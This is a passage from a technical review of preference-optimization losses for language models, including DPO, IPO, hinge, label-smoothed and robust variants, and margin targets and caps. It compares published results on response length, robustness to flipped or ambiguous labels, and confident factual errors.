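| Llama 3 Instruct, better labels | 1,920 | 2,000 | 1,830 | 1,938 |

DPO has the longest responses in only one of the five setups, which suggests that its logistic tail is not the main cause of long responses. On ArenaHard, DPO again had the longest answers only in the last setup, and it had the shortest of the three in the other four.

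The setup affected response length much more than the loss did. Answers grew by 42% to 72% in the Base setups, but changed by between −5% and +25% in the Instruct setups. The length bias in the preference data is one likely reason. Another is that the Base models' answers were short to begin with, so they had more room to grow.

But these comparisons are between whole methods, which differ in more than their losses' tails. Meng and colleagues tuned each method for quality, so the models didn't end up at the same β or the same KL divergence. Their SLiC is the original method, not the normalized hinge. They write IPO with a sum over tokens, but they trained with a Hugging Face code base, so their IPO runs may have averaged over tokens instead. Any of these differences could have cancelled an effect of the tail on length.

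None of these studies separates the effect of the loss's tail from that of length normalization. Grinsztajn and colleagues came closest by testing two losses with both summed and averaged log-probabilities, and the two losses behaved much alike. But they ran each version at its own best β, didn't match KL divergence and left out the hinge loss. Summed IPO also worked best with a target of Δ = 50, or about 1.35 per token for a pair of 37-token summaries. Many pairs may never have reached that target, so the length of IPO's responses is little evidence of how saturation affects length.

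## Which loss copes best with ambiguous and mislabelled pairs?

None of the three losses handles wrong labels clearly better than the others. When researchers flip 40% of the labels, the hinge loss performs slightly better than the logistic loss, and the squared loss does better in some settings and worse in others. Saturation matters less here than one might expect, because it applies to pairs that the model orders as labelled, and the model often orders a mislabelled pair the other way.

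### Pairs that the model orders against their label

Suppose an annotator picks the worse response by mistake. Training on similar pairs with correct labels teaches the model to prefer the better one, so the margin of the mislabelled pair becomes negative. At u = −3, the push towards the wrong label is 0.95 under the logistic loss, 1 under the hinge loss and 8 under the squared loss. These are respectively 1.9, 1 and 4 times the push each loss exerts at u = 0. The logistic push can never exceed twice its strength at u = 0, while the squared push has no limit.

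But the squared loss also keeps margins small, which makes u = −3 rarer. If correctly labelled pairs have settled at u = 1, a similar but mislabelled pair sits at about −1, where the squared loss pushes twice as hard as at the start. Under the logistic loss, the correctly labelled pairs might reach u = 4. The mislabelled pair would then sit near −4, where the logistic loss also pushes about twice as hard as at the start.

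Flipped labels also change the optimal solution. If a random fraction ε of the labels flip, the squared loss's ideal margin, 2p − 1, is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. In a linear model the average solution shrinks by the same factor, because the loss is an ordinary regression on labels of +1 and −1. With 10% flips every margin falls by 20%, and with 40% flips by 80%, but on average the order of the responses doesn't change. Multiplying β by 1 − 2ε would restore the original log-ratio margins, although the flips would still add random error.

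Flipped labels can hurt the hinge loss more. In the earlier example with a hard and an easy pair, it left the easy pair's margin at 3.08. If some copies of each pair have flipped labels, those copies pull the margin back once it passes 1. The only minimum then has both margins at 1, which is the squared loss's solution, including its misplaced penalty on feature 2. This holds for any flip rate between zero and one half, though with few flips the pull is weak and acts slowly. The logistic loss's solution ends up in the same direction, because equal flip rates give both pairs the same ideal margin.

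*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives a starker example from classification. On a dataset of three points, the hinge loss makes no errors when the labels are clean and misclassifies 50% with even a little noise. The paper's alternative is the "unhinged" loss, 1 − u, which classifies all three points correctly at every noise level. It works because f(u) + f(−u) is constant, so the expected loss under flips is

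(1 − ε) · f(u) + ε · f(−u) = (1 − 2ε) · f(u) + a constant

Flipped labels only rescale the unhinged loss and leave its minimum unchanged. But this loss pushes every pair at full strength however large its margin gets, so something else has to limit the margins.

### Losses that give up on contradicted labels

A loss can also satisfy this symmetry condition without pushing forever. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term σ(−u), which satisfies it because σ(−u) + σ(u) = 1, and whose push fades as u grows large in either direction. The full loss adds α times this term to the logistic loss and rescales the sum, with α = 14 in the main experiments. Because the logistic part keeps pushing when the model strongly contradicts a label, the total push there falls to about a quarter of its maximum instead of to zero.

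*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) goes further with Hölder-DPO. At its default setting, the training loss is 2σ(u)³ − 3σ(u)², and its push is 6σ(u)²σ(−u)². The push is the same at u = −3 as at u = 3, so the method treats a label the model strongly contradicts much like one it has already learned. The loss also satisfies the symmetry condition exactly.

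The Savage loss is an older example from classification. Tang and colleagues mention its reputation for robustness to outliers but didn't test it with flipped labels. The table shows each loss's push as a multiple of its push at u = 0.

| Loss | u = −6 | u = −3 | u = −1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | 7 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Savage | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
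| ROPO | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

Fujisawa and colleagues call a loss "redescending" if a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model approaches full confidence that the label is wrong. They prove that DPO lacks this property and that IPO is worse, since a flipped label's influence on it has no upper bound. However, the proof concerns the limit of infinite margins, and the squared loss does the most to keep margins finite. The result has little bearing on a run in which most margins stay between −2 and 2.

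Fading losses can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model hasn't learned yet. Every pair starts at u = 0, so every label gets a full push at first. But if the model quickly picks up a shortcut, such as preferring longer answers, the push from correct labels that contradict the shortcut fades along with the push from wrong ones.

### Two corrections that work in opposite directions

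Another approach keeps the logistic loss and corrects it for an assumed error rate ε. Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε. This is called label smoothing, and the loss becomes

(1 − ε) · log(1 + exp(−u)) + ε · log(1 + exp(u)) = log(1 + exp(−u)) + εu

The right-hand side follows because log(1 + exp(u)) equals log(1 + exp(−u)) + u. The push is σ(−u) − ε, so with label smoothing the logistic loss stops increasing the margin at u = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 when ε = 0.1. Beyond that point, the loss reduces the margin.

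Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased. They look for a loss whose average over random flips equals the logistic loss on clean labels, and arrive at robust DPO (rDPO):

log(1 + exp(−u)) − cu, where c = ε/(1 − 2ε)

We can check this by averaging the loss over a correct label, with probability 1 − ε, and a flipped one, with probability ε. The flip adds εu to the logistic part. The linear parts add up to −c(1 − 2ε)u = −εu, which cancels that term.

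cDPO and rDPO add linear terms of opposite sign to the logistic loss. The push of rDPO is σ(−u) + c, so a push of at least c remains on every pair, however well the model orders it. The constant c is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and rises to 2 at ε = 0.4, which is four times the logistic loss's initial push. For a single pair under gradient descent, the rDPO margin eventually grows in proportion to training time rather than to its logarithm. With ε = 0.1, it reaches about 14.5 at time 100 and 127 at time 1,000, compared with 4.6 and 6.9 for the logistic loss and a ceiling of 2.2 for cDPO.

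The right correction depends on whether the model memorizes individual labels or averages over similar pairs. If it memorizes them, rDPO's loss has no minimum, and cDPO's limit on the margin is useful. If it averages, flipped labels already limit the margin under the logistic loss, and cDPO counts the noise a second time. On pairs with one clearly better response and 10% flipped labels, cDPO lowers the ideal logistic margin from 2.2 to 1.5. At 40%, it lowers the margin from 0.41 to 0.08, which leaves little to learn.

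Even a perfect correction can't recover the information lost to flipped labels. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO at a flip rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much at 10% flips and 25 times as much at 40%. Their theory also assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice developers have to tune it.

### Experiments with all three losses

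Chowdhury and colleagues also ran a test that included both the hinge and the squared loss. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to label 10,000 pairs of continuations, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The same classifier scored the trained models' reviews. The table also gives the ideal margin for a pair with one clearly better response, using their version of IPO, whose target is u = 1/2.

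| Method | Ideal margin, 40% flips | Reward, 200 steps | Reward, 400 steps | Reward, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SLiC (hinge) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | no limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. The hinge loss finished 0.02 ahead of the logistic loss, but the DPO run dropped to 0.72 midway, so scores can vary by much more than that. IPO's deficit of 0.06 is more convincing.

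The final rewards follow the ideal margins closely. This may be because flips shrink the margins under most of these losses, and the models with the smallest margins moved least towards positive reviews. On this task, moving further from the starting model nearly always helps, because the classifier that scores the reviews also produced the labels. A smaller β might have closed much of the gap for IPO. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so we can't tell whether IPO learned worse preferences or just weaker ones.

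Liang and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on more realistic tasks, with two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model or, for summaries, with the responses labelled as chosen. The table shows win rates in percent with the original labels and with 40% of them flipped.

| Model and data | DPO, 0% | DPO, 40% | IPO, 0% | IPO, 40% |
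|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 82.7 | 88.5 | 82.9 |
| Mistral, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Mistral, Reddit summaries | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 44.7 | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama 2, Reddit summaries | 56.8 | 35.2 | 54.2 | 51.6 |

IPO lost less than DPO in three of the six settings. On average, DPO lost 10.0 points and IPO 7.3, but without the last row DPO lost 7.6 and IPO 8.3. At 20% flips, IPO did somewhat better, losing less than DPO in four settings and the same in one. Its average loss was still smaller without the last row, at 3.2 points against 4.3. The squared loss therefore wasn't fragile despite its strong reaction to contradicted labels, though its finite target didn't reliably protect it.

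Longer training made DPO more vulnerable to mislabelled pairs. On summaries with 20% of preference labels flipped, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, which fits the idea that memorization happens late in training.

### Do the specialized losses help?

ROPO held up best in the same experiments, losing 1.9 points on average when 40% of the labels were flipped. But the full method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and adds comparisons with newly sampled responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss. In an ablation with Mistral on UltraFeedback, the new loss alone had a win rate of 89.2% with the original labels and 86.3% with 40% flipped, compared with 90.6% and 82.7% for DPO. Letting the push fade therefore lowered the win rate slightly on the original labels but raised it by more on the noisy ones. Also discarding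 the high-loss pairs raised the win rate with 40% flipped to 88.1%.

Fujisawa and colleagues compared Hölder-DPO with DPO, cDPO, rDPO and another robust variant, but not with IPO or a hinge loss. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the preference labels flipped, Hölder-DPO's win rate with an 8-billion-parameter model was 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for rDPO. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%.

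They also repeated the film-review task, training for three epochs. Hölder-DPO again scored highest, with a reward of 0.94 with 40% of labels flipped, so rDPO must have scored lower. Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 0.99 for rDPO on the same task after about 1.5 epochs. Longer training may explain the drop, since rDPO's constant push does most damage when a model trains long enough to memorize wrong labels.

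In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three random seeds. They used a reward model to compare its answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
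|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate. cDPO, which saturates, did worse than plain DPO at every noise level, while rDPO, which never stops pushing, did better. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, rDPO also lost less than cDPO, an average of 4.4 points against 7.2 at 40% flips. These results are evidence against the idea that stopping early on well-ordered pairs is the best protection from wrong labels. A model trained with a loss that stops early also learns less from the correct labels, which are still the majority.

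### Can training find the wrong labels?

The last two methods in the table act on individual pairs. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight that starts at 1 and falls when the model contradicts the label. At 1/2 the pair has no effect, and at 0 the label counts as reversed. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each pair's margin with a running average, then divides the pair's weight between raising the margin, lowering it and pulling it towards zero.

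Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can identify reversed labels when each pair has only one label. Even if we know a pair's true margin u, and a correct and a reversed label are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess about whether the label is reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|u|)). At a margin of 2.2 that is 10%, because annotators with that preference would disagree with the majority 10% of the time even if no labels were reversed. Identifying every reversed label among n pairs requires margins of at least about log n, which is about 10 for a dataset of 20,000 pairs, and real preferences are rarely that strong.

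In the language-model experiment, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. At most half of its flags were correct, so weakening the suspected labels made more sense than reversing them. PLC-DPO was even less selective. The share of its total correction that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, as if it had chosen pairs at random. Cho and colleagues' own diagnostics are more favourable. With 20% of the pairs flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

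Yet the two methods had nearly the same average win rate, 54.1% and 54.0%, and both beat DPO without added label flips, so much of their advantage probably has little to do with finding wrong labels. Both weaken or counteract the push on some pairs. This changes how far the model moves and how easily it memorizes labels, which may help even with clean data.

When the dataset records who labelled each pair, *RE-PO* (2025) can estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their labels accordingly. The method works with both the logistic and squared losses, but the squared loss doesn't define a probability for each label, so the weights no longer have a strict statistical meaning.

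### Ambiguity is not the same as error

The minority's labels on an ambiguous pair reflect real disagreement, but in the data they can look exactly like mistakes. If 60% of labels favour A, annotators may be split 60–40, or they may all prefer A and have 40% of their labels flipped. The first case calls for a small margin and the second for a large one, but a loss that depends only on u and the label cannot distinguish them. The table shows what the corrections do at ε = 0.1 if the labels contain real disagreement and no errors.

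| Share preferring A | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.2 | infinite |
| cDPO | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| rDPO | 0.51 | infinite | infinite |

Robust DPO removes annotator disagreement that it treats as label noise, so when annotators split 90–10, the model learns to prefer the majority choice with certainty. Conservative DPO has the opposite error and makes the model's preference slightly weaker than the annotators' split.

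The fading losses also differ in their ideal margins. The Savage loss equals the squared error of the predicted probability, so its ideal margin is the log-odds, as under the logistic loss. Hölder-DPO at its default setting has an infinite ideal margin for any majority, however slim, because the majority's push is stronger than the minority's at every margin. The symmetric term in ROPO behaves the same way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and keep some of the logistic loss, partly because it gives softer preferences, which could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

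The right margin for a true tie is zero. Suppose half the labels favour each response, and something else, such as a general preference for long answers, has moved the margin to 1. The squared loss pulls it back with the same strength as its initial push, the logistic loss with 46% of its initial push, and the hinge loss not at all. If the dataset contains only one arbitrary label for the tie, every loss pushes towards that label. The hinge and squared losses have finite targets, which limit how far memorizing the label can move the model.

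Experiments that flip labels at random tell us little about ambiguous pairs. The film-review studies removed most of these before adding noise, because they kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1. Cho and colleagues tested ties directly by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with ones whose responses had equal scores. As the share of ties rose from 0% to 30%, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Learning arbitrary preferences therefore seems to make DPO perform worse, but Cho and colleagues did not test the hinge or squared loss in this way.

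The part of PLC-DPO that handles ties contributed little in an ablation on ordinary data. Removing it lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, whereas removing the part that reverses labels lowered it to 51.6%. The weight PLC-DPO gives to "tie" also rose only slightly with human disagreement. On a separate dataset with several annotators per pair, that weight averaged 0.081 when the annotators agreed unanimously and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie.

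Developers can also remove doubtful pairs before training. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to estimate that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data are wrong, then deleted the pairs it flagged. Every method they tested improved, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The estimate is less reliable at high noise levels. In the film-review test, it was 24% when the true rate was 40%.

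In many of the deleted examples they read, a user asked for something harmful and both responses provided it. Annotators had ranked these pairs inconsistently, as one would expect when neither response is acceptable. Reversing the labels wouldn't have helped, because the better response, a refusal, wasn't in the pair.

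## What do target margins and margin caps change?

A target margin makes the logistic loss push correctly ordered pairs harder, while a margin cap stops it from pushing them once they pass a threshold. Adding one fixed target margin to DPO made little difference in the most direct test. A cap also changed little in a single pass through the data, but over ten passes it prevented a drop in factual accuracy. Several newer methods that set a separate margin for each pair reportedly outperform DPO, although some push well-ordered pairs harder than DPO does and others push them less.

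### Raising the floor

A target margin γ shifts the logistic loss to the right:

log(1 + exp(−(u − γ)))

The push becomes σ(γ − u). The table compares it with the ordinary logistic push and with the push under a cap.

| Scaled margin u | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Target margin γ = 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| Cap at u = 3.8 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

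The word "target" is slightly misleading, because training doesn't stop when the margin u reaches γ. The push there is still half its maximum. In the single-pair model, the solution becomes u + exp(u − γ) = kt + exp(−γ), so after long training the margin is about γ higher than it would be without a target. At kt = 1,000, it is 8.4 instead of 6.9.

A target margin also changes the ideal margin when annotators disagree. With γ = 1.5, the ideal margin rises from 0.41 to 1.02 for a 60–40 split and from 2.20 to 3.59 for a 90–10 split, but stays at zero for a tie. It therefore grows by a larger factor for weak preferences than for strong ones, and it no longer equals the log-odds of the annotators' choice.

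SimPO and offset DPO use this loss. In SimPO, u is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Offset DPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, keeps DPO's usual margin and takes each pair's offset from a reward model.

DPO subtracts the reference model's log-ratio, so in effect it already sets a separate target for the trained model's log-ratio on each pair. The target is high where the reference model favours the chosen response and low where it favours the rejected one. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence to interpret SimPO's γ as a constant that replaces the reference model, so that every pair has the same target.

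The target margin γ can easily be set too high. When Fan and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO at β = 2, the win rate was 49% with γ = 1, 47% with γ = 3 and only 3% with γ = 6. The win rate stayed between 30% and 31% for all three values of γ when they used a different kind of data and β = 10. They attribute the contrast to the data, but β differed too. To reach u = γ, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must exceed the other response's by γ/β, which is 3 in the run with the 3% win rate and at most 0.6 in the runs at β = 10.

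*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest test of a fixed target margin. It compares Llama 3.2 3B trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and with a target margin of 1, using six random seeds and β = 0.1. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 71.15% without the target and 71.18% with it, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.74% for both. But a reward model trained on the same dataset scored the target-margin model's answers higher in 55% of comparisons. Average response length rose only from 1,800 to 1,823.

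The target plausibly has a small effect here. At the start, a target of 1 raises the push on every pair from 0.50 to 0.73, but the optimizer, AdamW, cancels most of a change shared by all pairs. The target can matter only once margins have spread out, when it gives well-ordered pairs relatively more weight.

### Putting a ceiling on the logistic loss

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest direct test of a cap. It studies confident errors, defined as wrong answers to factual questions with a geometric average token probability of at least 95%. In the Tülu 3 family of open models, these errors rose from 63 on 22,267 questions in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning and 621 after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning without preference pairs raised the count to 852, so DPO's loss can't be the only cause.

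Their remedy, bounded dynamic margin DPO, replaces u with the smaller of u and a ceiling M:

log(1 + exp(−min(u, M))), where M = 3.8 · exp(−H / log V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the first token of the response, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and would fall to 1.4 if it gave every token equal probability. The ceiling varies much less in practice. Mistral 7B's average entropy on the test questions was 0.91, and log V is 10.4, which gives a ceiling of about 3.5.

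The loss is identical to DPO's below the ceiling. Above it, the gradient is zero, as with the hinge loss, so the cap never pulls a margin back down. The cap also preserves more information about disagreement than the hinge loss. With a ceiling of 3.8, the ideal margin equals the log-odds for any pair with up to 97.8% agreement, and only pairs above that level share the same ideal margin.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten epochs. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors and answered 47.8% of the questions correctly. The table omits epochs 2, 3 and 5, for which the paper gives two conflicting sets of counts.

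| Epoch | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The cap reduced confident errors by 2.4% after one epoch and by 35% after eight. The early effect is small because the logistic push has already fallen to about 0.02 at u = 3.8, which leaves little for the cap to remove. In the single-pair model, a pair needs a training time of 47.5 to reach u = 3.8 under the logistic loss, compared with 1 to reach the corner of the hinge loss.

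The remaining push adds up over many epochs, so the logistic margin keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. With only 3,000 pairs, the model can memorize the labels, so no disagreement remains to limit the margins.

### Would a larger β or fewer epochs do as well?

Few developers would train for ten epochs on 3,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO had the same accuracy after one epoch as the capped model had after ten, and its count of confident errors was about 10% higher. Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the damage. Adding the cap to early stopping might remove the remaining difference of 150 errors.

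Raising β also helped. After one epoch, the numbers of confident errors were:

| β | DPO | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 1,599 |
| 0.1 | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| 0.2 | 1,595 | 1,593 |

At β = 0.2, the cap made no real difference. This resembles the earlier comparisons of IPO and DPO, where much of the squared loss's advantage came from moving the model less at the same β. Huang and colleagues conclude that the cap makes training insensitive to β, which is hard to reconcile with the formula because a ceiling of u = 3.8 corresponds to Δ = 76 at β = 0.05 but only 19 at β = 0.2.

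Making the ceiling depend on entropy helped little more than a fixed one. On a pilot set of 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine entropy-dependent ceilings produced between 138 and 143 each. Differences of a few errors could easily be noise.

The effect varied between models. When training started from the supervised Tülu 3 model, the cap reduced confident errors from 132 to 94 after two epochs. On Qwen3-8B, the capped model made 3.4% more confident errors than the uncapped one. Huang and colleagues treat this as a negative control because ordinary DPO didn't steadily increase Qwen3-8B's confidence in its next-token predictions. They measure that confidence by the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens on the test questions. The cap limits a different margin, so growth in this gap is only indirect evidence about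 how far training pushed the preference pairs.

A replication on Anthropic's dialogue data raises another doubt. The cap reduced confident errors by 5.3% after one epoch, more than on UltraFeedback, although the largest training margin was only 9, compared with 37 on UltraFeedback. If these figures are log-ratio margins, the largest scaled margin on the dialogue data was about 0.9. Few if any pairs could then have reached the cap, so the reduction would have to come from something else, such as variation between runs. The cap's exact value is also uncertain, because the main text gives a maximum of 3.8, while an appendix gives 3.0 and a stronger dependence on entropy for a run with the same error count.

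The only other preference loss in the study is SimPO, which made 1,687 confident errors after one epoch, compared with 1,641 for DPO and 1,580 for the capped loss. This order is consistent with the idea that pushing ordered pairs harder makes a model more confident, but SimPO also lacks a reference model. Huang and colleagues did not compare the cap with IPO, a hinge loss or label smoothing, which also stops the logistic loss from increasing the margin beyond a finite point. They also did not measure how often people or a judge model preferred the capped model's answers. The capped model kept its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, at 62.7% after ten epochs, while ordinary DPO fell to 61.8%. These results show that the cap preserves existing abilities during long training, but not how much it reduces preference learning.

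### Higher targets for clearer preferences

A single target margin or cap is the same whether the preferred response is barely better or much better. Methods that set a margin for each pair are meant to correct this, but some give the larger target to clear preferences and others to close ones.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give larger targets to pairs that the model already separates well. Their method, γ-PO, chooses the targets γᵢ by minimizing

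average of log(1 + exp(γᵢ − uᵢ)) + τ · KL(shares of the total target, equal shares)

Lowering a target reduces the first term most when uᵢ is small or negative, so pairs with small or negative uᵢ get the lowest targets. The second term, with weight τ, keeps the targets from spreading too far apart. The model then trains on the usual target-margin loss with these targets.

Compared with a fixed target, γ-PO pushes harder on pairs with large margins and less on pairs with small ones. For example, raising the target from 1 to 1.5 for a pair at u = 3 increases the push from 0.12 to 0.18, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 for a pair at u = 0 reduces the push from 0.73 to 0.62. The method works against the logistic loss's usual tendency to push less as the margin grows, on the grounds that pairs with small margins are more likely to have unreliable labels.

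Sun and colleagues applied the rule to DPO and SimPO with four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The DPO version's average over two AlpacaEval 2 scores and ArenaHard was higher than ordinary DPO's by 1.3 points on Llama 3, 1.1 on Mistral, 3.0 on Gemma 2 and 6.2 on Qwen 2.5. It was higher than IPO's by 1.1 to 14.3 points. On Llama 3, however, a baseline whose formula is label smoothing had the same average, 42.0%. Label smoothing weakens the push on correctly ordered pairs, so the gain can't depend simply on strengthening that push.

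Their explanation also predicts that the advantage grows when more labels are wrong. In their test with Mistral, the SimPO version beat ordinary SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. The method still helped with noisy labels, but no more than with the original ones.

Chittepu and colleagues get information about the strength of a preference from annotators instead of from the model. An annotator sees two preference pairs and decides which shows the clearer difference in quality. The current margin of the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger one:

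log(1 + exp(−(u_strong − m_weak)))

Here m_weak is the weaker pair's margin, limited to between 0 and 10. A slowly updated copy of the model supplies it, and the loss treats it as a constant, so training can't reduce the loss by lowering the weaker pair's margin.

This rule can greatly increase the push on well-ordered pairs. If both pairs are at u = 4, the push on the stronger one is 0.5, compared with 0.018 under ordinary DPO. The targets grow as margins grow across the dataset, and training became unstable without the limit of 10. The limit applies only to the target, so a pair whose margin passes 10 still receives a push, as under any logistic loss.

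The results depended on how the comparisons were chosen. With randomly drawn comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter model beat ordinary DPO in 62.4% of cases according to the reward model, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.2%, against 11.7% for DPO. Accuracy on held-out pairs didn't improve. When every pair served equally often as the stronger one, accuracy rose to 80.0%, but the win rate against DPO was only 57.8%. Random comparisons more often use clear preferences as the stronger pair, so training concentrates on them.

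Using the dataset's own quality scores as targets came close, with a win rate of 61.3% against DPO. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing how strong each preference is. In a more realistic test, where GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs drawn from a set of 5,000 preferences, the win rate against DPO was 62.2%. Chittepu and colleagues didn't test IPO. They also didn't match the models' KL divergence, so a larger change from the reference model could account for some of the improvement.

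### Higher targets for close preferences

Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO has the opposite aim, widening small preferences and shrinking large ones. It uses a reward model's score gap h between the chosen and rejected responses to weight each pair's logistic loss:

weight = σ(c · h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and 1 otherwise

The coefficient c is above 1 when the absolute gap is below the threshold τ, and below 1 when the gap is above τ. For close pairs whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal margin becomes c · h instead of h.

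Rho states the same result for easy pairs, but the exception in its weight changes that result. When an easy pair carries the unexpected label, h is below −τ and the pair's weight is 1. Balancing the two labels then gives an ideal margin of log σ(c · h) + log(1 + exp(h)), which is at most 0.69 lower than the original. The weights also don't depend on the trained model's margin, so they don't cap it. If the model memorizes a single label, the ideal margin is still infinite.

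With c = 4, the method gives a weight of 1.4 to a label that agrees with the reward model by a gap of 0.5, 0.32 to one that contradicts it by 0.5, and 0.003 to one that contradicts it by 2. On an easy pair with h = 8 and c = 0.5, the weight is 0.98, almost the same as under DPO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring labels that the reward model contradicts. That would also help explain why strengthening small preferences produced most of the gain in the ablation described earlier.

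In Rho's summarization experiment, the method had a large lead over DPO and IPO but led β-DPO by only 2 to 11 net percentage points. β-DPO adjusts β from batch to batch and filters out some pairs. The part of the method that weakens easy pairs improved the result by a further 5 points when the model always chose the most likely next token, but made no clear difference when it sampled at higher temperatures.

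### Dropping pairs that are already well separated

ξ-DPO comes closest to a direct test of whether a loss should stop at its target or pull margins back. Fan and colleagues divide the difference between the average log-probabilities per token by the size of their sum:

m = (a_chosen − a_rejected) / |a_chosen + a_rejected|

The result, m, lies between −1 and 1. If the average is −0.5 for the chosen response and −1.04 for the rejected one, m is 0.35. In its strict form the loss is max(0, ξ − m)², a squared hinge with a target of ξ, so the gradient is zero above the target. The standard version leaves a very small gradient there. Both versions limit the push on correctly ordered pairs and push hardest on pairs far below the target.

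On Llama 3 8B, the standard version had a length-corrected win rate of 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and the strict version 57.2%. When Fan and colleagues instead used the full squared loss, which pulls pairs above ξ back down, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the model's 24.0% before training.

The result doesn't apply directly to IPO, where every pair starts at u = 0, below the target, whereas 5% of pairs here started above it. IPO also pulls margins back, yet it scored 40.6% on the same data, and Tang and colleagues found similar peak quality with the squared loss and the squared hinge. Pulling margins back seems to do the most harm when the loss has no reference model and many pairs would otherwise end training above the target.

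Setting the target too high was just as damaging. Fan and colleagues choose ξ as a percentile of the values of m before training. Moving from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile cut the Llama 3 score from 57.5% to 19.2%, and the model began to repeat itself. The same change raised the Mistral score from 29.3% to 33.2%. They recommend the higher percentile for data labelled by a weaker reward model, because they expect such data to contain larger gaps. But their two Llama 3 datasets have nearly identical distributions of m, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35, and Fan and colleagues set the targets to 0.90 and 0.35 respectively. The measured gaps alone therefore don't determine the right target.

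The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the two studies that include both DPO and IPO on similar data.

| Study and model | IPO | DPO | SimPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
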